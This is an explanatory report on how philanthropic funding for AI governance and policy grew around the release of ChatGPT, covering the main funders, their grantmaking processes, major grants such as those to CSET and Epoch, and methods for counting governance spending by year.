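# The growth of philanthropic funding for AI governance and policy after ChatGPT

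## The funders, their grants and the events of 2022 to 2026

Philanthropic funding for AI governance pays for work on the rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. It funds policy researchers at think tanks and universities, places technical specialists in government offices, and supports work on international agreements. The field was small when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its main donors increased their funding from 2023.

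Many of those donors are existential-risk funders, philanthropies that fund AI work mainly to reduce the chance of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The largest is Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe the dangers that concern it most. Someone could use AI to design a biological weapon or entrench a dictatorship. People could lose control of AI systems that act on their own. Military and information systems could also change faster than governments can react, risking accidental war.

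### What AI governance covers

Open Philanthropy uses a definition of AI governance from 2020. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Luke Muehlhauser, who directs its AI governance programme, defined the term as "local and global norms, policies, laws, processes, politics, and institutions (not just governments)" that shape how the development and use of AI affect society. This covers a company's own rule for when to hold back a model as well as statutes and treaties. It excludes alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems do what their users intend, although the same funders pay for both.

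Open Philanthropy set out to fund only the work under that heading that might improve the outcome of transformative AI, meaning software with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution had. The definition depends on the size of the impact, so AI could qualify without matching human intelligence. Muehlhauser gives the example of narrow systems that automate parts of nuclear command in the United States and Russia and so become the main cause of an unintended nuclear war. Grantees did not have to care about transformative AI themselves. A think tank could take the money to advise officials on technological competition between great powers, as long as Open Philanthropy believed the work had a decent chance of helping in the long run.

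Muehlhauser also separated governance research from governance practice and influence. Research improves the understanding of what good governance would look like, while practice and influence make companies and governments more likely to adopt it. He opened with an example from 1991 that includes both. The research was a report by Ash Carter and his co-authors for a task force on the nuclear weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union, which the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded. The president of the Carnegie foundation then arranged for them to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter stayed behind to draft a bill with Senate staff. The resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Muehlhauser used the example only to show how much technology governance can achieve, and said he was not suggesting that the risks from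 AI resemble those from loose Soviet warheads.

In AI policy, the same organisation often does both kinds of work, and its staff may publish a paper and brief an official on the same day. In their 2025 description of the field, Berger and Oehlsen instead sorted policy work by its target, listing private governance (for example, commitments by AI companies to add safeguards if their models reach certain capabilities), national policy and multilateral work.

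### The main funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and Tuna left a reporting job at the Wall Street Journal in 2011 to work on their giving full-time. Open Philanthropy has funded AI safety since 2015, as one of more than a dozen causes. By the time it was renamed Coefficient Giving, it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion across all its causes, by its own count (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and the largest share went to global health.

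Good Ventures is still the main source of its money, but other donors supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. The couple also have a financial tie to the AI industry through Moskovitz's 2021 investment in Anthropic, a stake that Forbes India valued at about $500 million in November 2025. They moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly, Tuna said, to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

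The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has made grants since 2019, organises grant rounds chiefly for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and one of Skype's founding engineers. Its 2025 round totalled $34.33 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies about $29 million of that as AI funding. Tallinn also gives through other channels. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, he reported $51 million of grants for 2024, the last year of a five-year pledge that he had tied to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. For 2026, the fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million, and it added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

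The Long-Term Future Fund began making small grants, many to individuals, in 2017. It is part of EA Funds, a group of pooled funds that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers are now closing it. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that few others made AI safety grants when the fund started, but several grantmakers now do so on a large scale. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, opened in August 2026 with full-time staff. It backs early-stage technical safety and governance projects, and its typical grants are $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

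Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors. Its staff draw up giving plans and recommend grants, and the donors decide. It has also run the Emerging Challenges Fund, which is open to the public. That fund will make its final round of grants in late 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

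The Future of Life Institute is harder to classify, because it raises money, gives money away and campaigns in its own name. Tallinn co-founded it and helped fund it. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Open Philanthropy contributed to its first round of academic grants on AI risk. In 2021 it received a cryptocurrency donation that *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* values at $665 million, far more than any other fund in the field then had for AI. It pays for doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships, among other things.

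These funders also fund one another. Open Philanthropy provided about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and it gave Longview early support for its running costs. Adding up the funders' published totals will therefore count some dollars twice.

### How a grant comes about

At Coefficient Giving a grant usually starts with a member of staff who goes looking for a recipient, although the organisation sometimes invites applications. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* divides the work into five stages:

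1. The grant investigator talks to a possible recipient and writes a short note for senior colleagues, to learn whether they are interested before anyone spends much time.
2. The investigator examines the plan, the case that it would do good, and what the recipient would do with a larger or smaller sum. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the recipient's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months.
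3. Senior leaders read a fuller write-up and decide, often within one or two weeks.
4. Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to the body that will pay, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That body makes its own legal checks and formally approves the grant.
5. After payment the investigator checks in with the recipient, commonly every six months. Most recipients owe no formal written report, but grants that involve lobbying can carry a legal duty to report. A renewal requires a new investigation.

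The company that employs most of Coefficient Giving's staff generally doesn't pay grants itself, which is why funders of this kind speak of "recommending" a grant. The organization that pays can legally refuse, but more than 99.5% of the grants that passed the third stage have been paid, so the decision is effectively made at that stage. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for an American non-profit and 76 days for a foreign university. On these figures, a simple grant to a Washington think tank takes roughly two to four months from the start of the investigation to payment.

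The system relies heavily on the judgment of individual grantmakers. Open Philanthropy formalised this in 2017 as the "50/40/10 rule". Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then the executive director, had to understand and accept the case for at least half of a programme officer's grantmaking. Up to another 40% could consist of grants they could easily imagine accepting if they knew more. The last 10% was at the officer's discretion, subject to basic checks. No grant needed a strong track record or a demonstrable evidence base. Spending therefore depends on staff as well as money. Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that annual spending on AI governance fluctuated greatly with the staff time available and the opportunities that turned up.

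The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes applications and uses software to help decide how to divide its budget. For each applicant, every outside evaluator (a "recommender") enters a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good they think one more dollar would do at each level of funding. If the curve starts high and drops fast, the recommender thinks the first $100,000 matters a great deal and the next $100,000 hardly at all. Tallinn enters his own curves to show how much he wants to defer to each recommender. The software then simulates many ways of delegating the budget among the recommenders. They revise their curves as they talk to each other, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts. A round takes six to eight months. Applicants can receive a smaller "speculation grant" earlier, usually within a month of its approval.

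Some of the money recommended through this process is paid only if outside donors also give. In the 2025 round, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford University, was recommended for $756,000. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows that $60,000 of this was a speculation grant and the other $696,000 was a matching pledge from Tallinn. Across the round, about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million depended on matching. The evaluators also differed widely on the centre. The six recommenders in the fund's main track assigned it nothing, and nearly all of its money came from three recommenders in a track on fairness and from a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves.

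Typical grant sizes differ about tenfold between funders. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the median AI safety grant at $257,000 for Open Philanthropy, $100,000 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $25,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund.

Grants also differ in how recipients may spend them. An organisation can spend general support on anything within its mission, while project money pays for one study, one programme or one person's research. In April 2023, for instance, Open Philanthropy gave $6.9 million in general support to Epoch, a research group that tracks the progress of AI. That November, it gave the research group EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Some grants fall in between, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $1.02 million to the RAND Corporation in 2025, which was general support but only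 for RAND's centre on technology and security policy.

General support lets a recipient change plans when politics changes. It also makes spending on governance hard to measure, because one organisation may pay for policy work, technical research and public education from the same account. When Muehlhauser listed Open Philanthropy's grants in 2020, he could only sort them into bands by his guess of the share that went to governance: more than 90%, between 35% and 90%, or less than 35%. Spending in a given year is also hard to measure, because funders announce the full sum they have promised, which they may pay over several years. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy promised the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley $11 million over five years.

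### Dates

- 11 November 2022: The cryptocurrency exchange FTX files for bankruptcy, and the FTX Future Fund, a large new donor to AI safety, shuts down.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter that calls for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems.
- 24 April 2023: The British government announces £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models.
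- 30 May 2023: Leading researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- 21–22 May 2024: South Korea and Britain hold the second summit, in Seoul.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
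- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the third summit, in Paris.
- February 2026: India hosts the fourth, in New Delhi.
- 27 July 2026: The European Union postpones its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.
- 25 September 2026: The United States announces an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios (September 2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
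- 29 September 2026: Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*.

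## What was funded before ChatGPT, and why funders held back

Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance go back to 2015. In his 2020 statement of priorities, Muehlhauser listed all 37 grants it had made at least partly for their effect on governance. By his rough guess, 22 of them paid almost entirely for governance work. The other 15 went to organisations that also did other work, such as OpenAI, the Future of Life Institute and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Of the 22, 14 date from 2020 alone, so the number of grants was rising well before ChatGPT. It is harder to tell from the list how the amount of money changed, because single grants ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to $55 million.

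### Scholars, reports and seminars

In 2016, the earliest grant on the list to go almost entirely to governance paid Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, to study how AI might develop. He planned to examine a future in which AI grows out of many separate pieces of software and no single firm or state controls it. Good Ventures hoped the research would lead to a book.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Yale University $299,320 for political scientist Allan Dafoe's research on the global politics of advanced AI. The money covered two research assistants and Dafoe's work at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research institute that studied global catastrophic risks, according to Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy gave Oxford about $430,000 for the same research in 2018. The Future of Life Institute also supported Dafoe, with $276,000. According to the project's abstract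 in the Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme*, avoiding the worst risks would require institutions that did not yet exist, and the need to design them had "so far inspired very little academic work". Dafoe's group at Oxford became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

Some governance funding also came as part of much larger grants. In 2018 Open Philanthropy promised the Future of Humanity Institute up to £13.4 million over three years for work on AI, biosecurity and long-range strategy. Muehlhauser guessed that less than 35% of this supported governance. Even a tenth of the full amount would have exceeded Open Philanthropy's two grants for Dafoe's research combined.

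Legal scholars also received money. In May 2017, a $1.54 million gift allowed Edward Parson and Richard Re, who taught law at UCLA, to hire two fellows for three years of research and workshops, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*.

In Washington, Open Philanthropy looked for people whom officials already trusted, such as Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. In August 2017, it gave the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, $260,000 for Danzig's work, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Technological Risks and National Security*. Danzig used the grant to produce *Technology Roulette*, a report for the national security community on the risk of losing control of advanced technology. A year later, he received another $400,352 to take the report's ideas to government officials, according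 to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave the Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, $400,000 for two years of seminars on AI policy. It hoped the seminars would inform policy discussions and help it find influential experts, which it called a key part of its AI policy strategy. It gave $368,440 in February 2020 and $496,540 in June 2020 for more seminars, according to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)* and *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (June 2020)*. The centre then used a further $291,214 to test a training programme, as Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program* shows. According to Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab*, staff from Congress and the executive branch attend a six-week seminar series for the training, which covers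 basic questions such as what machine learning is and how neural networks work.

### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy made the largest of the early governance grants, promising Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. CSET planned to follow technical developments abroad, brief officials on practical policy options and prepare its staff and students for policy jobs.

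Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* drew on Danzig's report to justify the grant. Danzig had argued that national security officials pay too much attention to technological superiority, which does not protect a country from accidents or from the way its actions interact with its rivals'. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were of this kind, such as an arms race or a crisis in which one side strikes first because it fears losing its weapons. A government that only tried to stay ahead could make both more likely, so the staff wanted officials to have advisers who took such risks seriously.

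The staff also wrote that advice on AI might be premature because people did not yet understand the technology's risks well. They worried that CSET could contribute to early, harmful regulation by drawing attention to AI as a security issue. They went ahead because they believed that CSET shared their caution, but added that they would have to reconsider their support if Matheny left.

Good Ventures lists a second grant of $8 million from January 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy added a third of $38.92 million over three years. Both were for general support, and they brought the total to $101.92 million. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported the last grant as $42 million in *CSET receives 42 million grant set to self fund through 2025*, but the funder's own figure is the better one to use. Dewey Murdick, who had succeeded Matheny as director by then, told the paper that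 the original grant was "basically a risk" and called the new one a validation of CSET's work, though he had an obvious interest in seeing it that way. The article also cites CSET's more than 120 published reports, but that number measures output, not whether officials acted on the reports.

If CSET spread each grant evenly over its term, the 2019 grant was worth $11 million a year and the August 2021 grant about $13 million a year. The Hoya reported that CSET could sustain itself through 2025. CSET, one of Washington's main sources of advice on AI, had secured this money before ChatGPT existed, so a count of new grants in 2023 would miss the work it was still paying for.

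The Hewlett Foundation, a large general-purpose foundation, also gave CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity $2 million in November 2019, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University*. It gave the programme another $3 million in March 2022.

### Sign uncertainty

Almost none of this money went towards a particular law. Muehlhauser said in 2020 that this was because nobody knew which laws would help. He wrote about "intermediate goals", which people pursue because they expect them to improve later outcomes. Requiring AI developers to hold a licence would be one example.

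Muehlhauser illustrated the difficulty with two examples. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might increase them by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI progress might speed up economic growth and so make politics less of a fight over fixed resources, but it would also leave less time to develop safeguards. In both cases Muehlhauser was unsure whether the goal was achievable, as funders often are, and also whether achieving it would do good or harm. He called the second problem "sign uncertainty".

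He worked through its effect with two imaginary grants of $1 million, each with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. The only difference is that one might also do harm.

| Possible result | Grant with no risk of harm | Grant that might do harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | 60% | 40% |
| Gain of 100 units | 40% | 40% |
| Loss of 100 units | 0% | 20% |
| Expected benefit | 0.4 × 100 = 40 units | (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units |
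| Cost per unit of expected benefit | $25,000 | $50,000 |

The grant that might do harm is twice as likely to produce a large benefit as a large loss, but the risk of harm doubles the cost of each unit of expected benefit. If the chance of harm rose to 30%, that cost would reach $100,000, and at 40% the expected benefit would be zero.

Open Philanthropy funds only work that it expects to do enough good per dollar. A funder willing to pay up to $40,000 per unit, for example, would accept the safe grant and reject the risky one. Muehlhauser did not give an actual threshold for this kind of work, and said that Open Philanthropy was still deciding on one.

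Open Philanthropy describes its approach as "hits-based giving", meaning that it accepts many failures for the chance of a few very large successes. That tolerance is limited when a grant might do harm, because a harmful grant cancels out some of the good that other grants do as well as wasting its own cost. Muehlhauser said he had met sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether a grant would do good or harm, more often in AI governance than in some of the organisation's other areas, including technical work on alignment. This helps explain why Open Philanthropy was cautious about legislation despite its willingness to take risks.

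The same arithmetic also supports paying for research first. If a study could show in advance whether a proposal belonged to the harmful 20%, the funder could reject the harmful ones, and the expected benefit would rise from 20 units back to 40. Real research is never that conclusive, but even a partial answer has some value when the alternative is guessing.

For these reasons, Open Philanthropy funded research on how AI might develop and which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. It also funded scholarships and careers advice to bring capable people into the field, and training and advice for governments and companies, for example through CSET and the Wilson Center. It supported a few intermediate goals directly, including better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems (strong evidence that a system will work safely and as intended) and wider awareness of how hard such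 assurance is to achieve. But Muehlhauser had no concrete list of such goals, because his views on their likely effects were still changing as he learned more.

Advice and training could also do more harm than good, which was the worry about CSET and premature regulation, but they leave more room to change course than a campaign for a particular bill. Such a campaign is useful only if the bill is good, whereas an official who understands neural networks can use that knowledge to support a good bill or oppose a bad one.

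Berger and Oehlsen gave a similar account in 2025. They recalled that the field had offered few obvious ways to improve the outcome of transformative AI, so Open Philanthropy gave its grantees a lot of freedom and often funded people who disagreed with each other. Their account is not independent confirmation, because it relies partly on Muehlhauser's 2020 statement, which they quote. His statement is better evidence because he wrote it before anyone knew how politics would change. It does not show how much of the restraint came from doubts about policy and how much from the shortage of staff time and good opportunities that he also mentioned.

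### The Nunn-Lugar example

Muehlhauser did expect expert work could sometimes change policy quickly, as his account of the 1991 Nunn-Lugar programme shows. The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and over a million people worked at its nuclear facilities. Dick Cheney, then US Secretary of Defense, pointed out that if the Soviets kept control of 99% of 25,000 weapons, 250 would still be unaccounted for.

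When Ash Carter presented his team's findings that November, Senators Nunn and Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar plan. Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect" and that the two senators built a consensus among their colleagues within three or four weeks. The resulting law provided hundreds of millions of dollars to help the former Soviet states dismantle and secure their weapons.

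Timing explains much of the result. The two foundations behind Carter's report had paid for it before there was a bill, so his team had a plan ready when the Soviet collapse made senators look for one. A foundation that waited for the senators to ask would probably have been too late. But the foundations did not create the political opportunity, and the senators' earlier work makes it hard to know what would have happened without the report.

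Muehlhauser did not draw a general theory of timing from this story, and he warned that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything as successful in AI. The CSET grant is clearer evidence that the organisation was preparing for a political opportunity. Its staff wrote in 2019 that, if AI research kept progressing quickly, "demands for government action will become more frequent". They expected the effects of that action to depend on details nobody could yet foresee, and they wanted well-informed advisers in place before the demands came. This suggests that Open Philanthropy had expected the kind of political attention AI received after ChatGPT, although it had not predicted when it would come.

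### Grants in 2022

Governance grants were already getting larger in the months before ChatGPT. In January 2022 the Wilson Center received $2.01 million over two years to train congressional staff and other policymakers, according to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)*. Its four earlier grants for AI seminars and training totaled about $1.56 million. In March the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace received $597,717 for two years of research on international AI governance under Matt Sheehan, according to Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2022)*.

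The change was greatest at CNAS. Its early grants had been small, including a $24,350 grant from Open Philanthropy to plan possible AI governance projects. In July 2022 CNAS received $4.82 million over three years for AI policy and governance, according to the original version of Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*. This was twelve times the 2018 grant for Danzig's work. The amount was updated in April 2024, and Good Ventures now lists it as $5.15 million, still dated July 2022. Using the current figure would therefore overstate what Open Philanthropy had promised before ChatGPT by $333,000.

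The FTX Future Fund, the other new source of money that year, opened in February 2022. By late June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to FTX Future Fund (2022). Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million. The fund did not publish a separate figure for governance, and several of its largest AI grants were for technical work, such as $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. The clearest governance grant was $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists to fund a researcher and an assistant for three years of work on AI policy and high-skilled immigration.

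That grant came through a system designed for speed. The fund gave more than 100 outside people, called regrantors, their own budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. Its staff usually approved regrantors' proposals within 72 hours, checking mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruism community. The staff admitted that they might have rejected some worthwhile proposals because they were unsure about the downsides, so the fund shared some of Open Philanthropy's caution even though it moved much faster. It shut down when FTX collapsed that November.

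The 2022 governance grants were larger than most earlier ones, but they still paid for training, research and general policy work. Judging by these grants, funders had begun to spend more on AI governance before ChatGPT but had not yet committed to particular laws.

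## Which grants count, and how much the total grew

The main funders report their total giving to AI work and rarely separate governance from technical research. Estimating governance spending therefore requires sorting individual grants, and the result depends heavily on how a few large borderline grants are classified.

### A counting rule

In 2020, Muehlhauser sorted Open Philanthropy's 37 grants by the estimated percentage of each that counted as governance. He put 22 above 90%, four between 35% and 90%, and 11 below 35%. Two of the middle four went to AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop. The other two went to OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He chose the cutoffs for convenience, and the estimates played no official role in budgeting.

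Rough as they are, the bands avoid a forced yes or no about an organisation that does several things. They suggest this counting rule:

- A grant counts as AI governance if the work it pays for would reduce risk mainly by changing or enforcing a rule, such as a law, a technical standard, a company policy or an international agreement.
- The work decides the matter. The recipient's name, the fund that books the grant and the job titles of the staff who recommended it are only clues.
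- If more than 90% of the money pays for such work, the whole grant goes into a narrow total. If the share is between 35% and 90%, the grant goes only into a broad total. Below 35%, it goes into neither.

In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether the work would still be worth funding if no government or company ever changed or enforced a rule because of it. Drafting a licensing law counts as governance work because it would not be worth funding in that case, whereas developing a safer way to train a model still would be.

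### Hard cases

CSET, a research institute that also trains officials, is fairly easy to classify. Its reports, briefings and training are all meant to inform the same government decisions, so its grants count in full. Grants are harder to classify when the training they fund also prepares people for technical work. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI, a research non-profit, $6.65 million over two years for events and outreach to build the fields of both AI safety research and governance, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*. That grant belongs in the middle band, so between $2.3 million and $6 million of it paid for governance.

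Model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, are harder to classify. A regulator might use a test to decide whether a company has met a safety requirement, and the company might use the same test to find faults before release. Developing the test is technical research, because developers would want it even without a regulator. Advising a safety institute on how to run it, or writing a pass mark into a standard, is governance. General support for an evaluation group can pay for both kinds of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 grants included $882,000 for Apollo Research and $325,000 for the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Such grants belong in the broad total only if the group spends at least a third or so of its time on work for governments, which can't be determined from the amounts alone.

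Chip security research can also be either governance or security. Some of it would help a government detect whether exported AI chips had reached a country it wanted to keep them from, or help states verify an agreement to limit the training of large models. That work counts as governance because its purpose is to make a rule enforceable. Open Philanthropy seems to have classified it similarly, since its call for governance proposals listed "technical AI governance" first among its subject areas. Protecting a company's data centre from thieves is useful without any such rule, so it is better classed as security.

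The most consequential case is Epoch AI, the research group that tracks AI progress. In 2026 Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch with $68 million over three years (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). The money will expand Epoch's data and benchmarking work and add programmes on the economics of AI. Coefficient Giving expects Epoch to roughly triple its capacity, which fits the size of the grant. The renewal is more than double Coefficient Giving's support over the previous four years, so its average annual support rises from less than $8.5 million to about $22.7 million.

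There is a good case for counting the renewal as governance. Muehlhauser, who directs the governance programme, recommended it with his colleague Catherine Brewer, and his 2020 priorities for governance grants included research on how AI may develop over time. The funding overview also lists Epoch with GovAI and CSET among organisations doing non-technical work in areas such as governance. But much of Epoch's output is general information about AI, which researchers and companies can use for purposes unrelated to regulation.

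Like Epoch, AI Impacts studied the course of AI progress, for example by surveying researchers about when AI would outperform people, and Muehlhauser put both of its grants in the middle band. If Epoch's renewal goes there too, between $23.8 million and $61.2 million of it counts as governance. That range is about $37 million wide, more than four times the latest CNAS grant, so an estimate for 2026 can change a great deal even if the list of grants stays the same.

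Sometimes the funder does not decide how its money will be used. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $6 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, CSET's former director. Matheny assigned it to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Before he did, the only basis for classifying the gift was that Trevor Levin, of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, had recommended it.

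Grant descriptions are a better guide to which grants count than database labels. In February 2025 GovAI received two grants for general support that together came to $2,995,207. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* labels them "Global Catastrophic Risks", while Open Philanthropy's own list puts them under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so a filter for AI grants would find them only in Open Philanthropy's list. The FAR.AI grant is under a third label, for capacity building. A search for "policy" would also miss the GovAI grants, because their description uses only the word "governance". Open Philanthropy's list also has two GovAI grants from November 2024 with identical titles, one of $400,000 and one of $600,000, and a researcher who deleted apparent duplicates would lose one of them.

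### Spreading grants over their terms

Funders usually record the full amount of a multi-year grant in the year they commit it, which can make the trend misleading even if every grant is classified correctly. The alternative is to spread the amount evenly over the years the grant covers. A grant of *A* dollars over *T* years then adds *A*/*T* to each year's total, instead of adding *A* to the first year's.

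The grant that launched CSET shows how much the method of counting multi-year grants matters. Spread over its term, Open Philanthropy's $55 million comes to $11 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Suppose a funder made this grant, and its other governance grants, each lasting one year, rose from $5 million in 2019 to $25 million in 2023. If the funder counted the whole CSET grant in 2019, its total would fall 58%, from $60 million to $25 million. If it spread the grant over its term, the total would rise from $16 million to $36 million, which is closer to what the recipients could spend in each year.

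CSET's two later grants add a complication because Good Ventures gives no term for the first, which was for $8 million. The table below, in millions of dollars, shows three ways to assign the same $101.92 million.

| Year | Booked in the year of the award | Spread over the stated terms | Spread evenly through 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 55.0 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| 2020 | 0 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
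| 2021 | 46.9 | 24.4 | 14.6 |
| 2022 | 0 | 24.0 | 14.6 |
| 2023 | 0 | 24.0 | 14.6 |
| 2024 | 0 | 7.6 | 14.6 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 14.6 |

The middle method spreads the last grant over three years from August 2021 and treats the $8 million as money for 2021. The right-hand column instead follows The Hoya's report that CSET could sustain itself through 2025. The right-hand column is probably more realistic, since the grants were for general support and CSET could save some of the money for later. But a count of grants can't confirm this, because it depends on CSET's own budget.

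CNAS's latest grant for AI policy and governance is $8,324,325 over three years, according to Good Ventures, or about $2.8 million a year. It follows a three-year grant from July 2022, now listed at $5.15 million, or about $1.7 million a year. Counting each grant in the year it was awarded puts all of this funding in two separate years, while spreading each grant evenly over its term shows continuous funding that rises by about 62% at the renewal.

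Grant length also matters when comparing recipients. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received a two-year grant of $11,510,081 in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. The grant is 38% larger than CNAS's in total but about twice as large per year, at $5.8 million.

### Revisions, delays and missing donors

Funders sometimes change the amount of an old grant. In April 2024, Open Philanthropy changed its 2022 grant to CNAS and its grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* now lists at $11,955,246. The CNAS revision was only about 7%, so such changes matter much less than multi-year terms.

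A funder may also fail to pay a grant it has promised. The funding overview estimates the FTX Future Fund's AI grants at about $32 million by August 2022, but says this may be too high because the fund may never have paid some of them. The estimate excludes grants made after 1 August, and recipients had to return many of those in FTX's bankruptcy.

Late publication of grants mostly affects the latest year in a series. The funding overview was last updated in January 2025 with the 2024 data then available, so it lacks any 2024 grants that funders published afterwards. A fall in the final year may only mean that the list is incomplete.

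Published totals leave out some donors. Longview's clients, for example, may not announce their gifts. A count based only on Good Ventures' website could also miss grants funded by Coefficient Giving's other donors. These gaps probably make the totals too low, and they may have widened since 2023 as new donors arrived. Double counting has the opposite effect, and the overview avoids one source of it by excluding Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, which came to $3.1 million in 2023.

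### Totals by year

The next table gives the best figures available for each year. The second column is a minimum because it adds up only grants that clearly belong in the narrow total and whose amounts are known. Each grant is counted in the year it was awarded. The other two columns include technical research and other AI work.

| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving: identified governance grants | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving: wider AI total | Other funders: AI totals |
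| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | $55 million | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| 2020 | At least $0.86 million | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| 2021 | At least $46.9 million | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| 2022 | At least $7.4 million | No comparable figure | FTX Future Fund: about $32 million |
| 2023 | Unknown | $46 million | Survival and Flourishing Fund: about $30 million; Long-Term Future Fund: about $4.3 million |
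| 2024 | At least $1 million | $168 million | Long-Term Future Fund: over $5 million expected |
| 2025 | At least $14.9 million | $351 million | Survival and Flourishing Fund: about $29 million |
| 2026 | Unknown; Epoch AI's $68 million is in the broad total only | Over $1 billion expected | Survival and Flourishing Fund: $20 million to $40 million planned, not all for AI |

The second column is much more complete for some years than for others, so it does not show a trend. The 2019 figure is the firmest, because CSET's grant was the only one that year in Muehlhauser's top band and there were none in the middle band. The top-band grants came to only about $2.1 million in 2017 and $1.2 million in 2018. His list has 14 top-band grants for 2020, but the minimum for that year includes only two of them, both to the Wilson Center. The 2022 figure is the sum of the grants to the Wilson Center, Carnegie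 and CNAS, at the amounts first promised. The 2024 figure consists of two grants to GovAI, and the 2025 figure combines GovAI's grants with the one to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

The 2023 totals for all AI safety work come from the funding overview, which counts grants listed in the funders' databases. It includes governance organisations in AI safety but gives no separate total for them. It assumes that about two thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's $6.67 million in grants went to AI safety. The totals exclude smaller funds, academic grants and most individual donors. They also exclude company spending on safety staff, which the overview puts at about $32 million a year for four AI companies.

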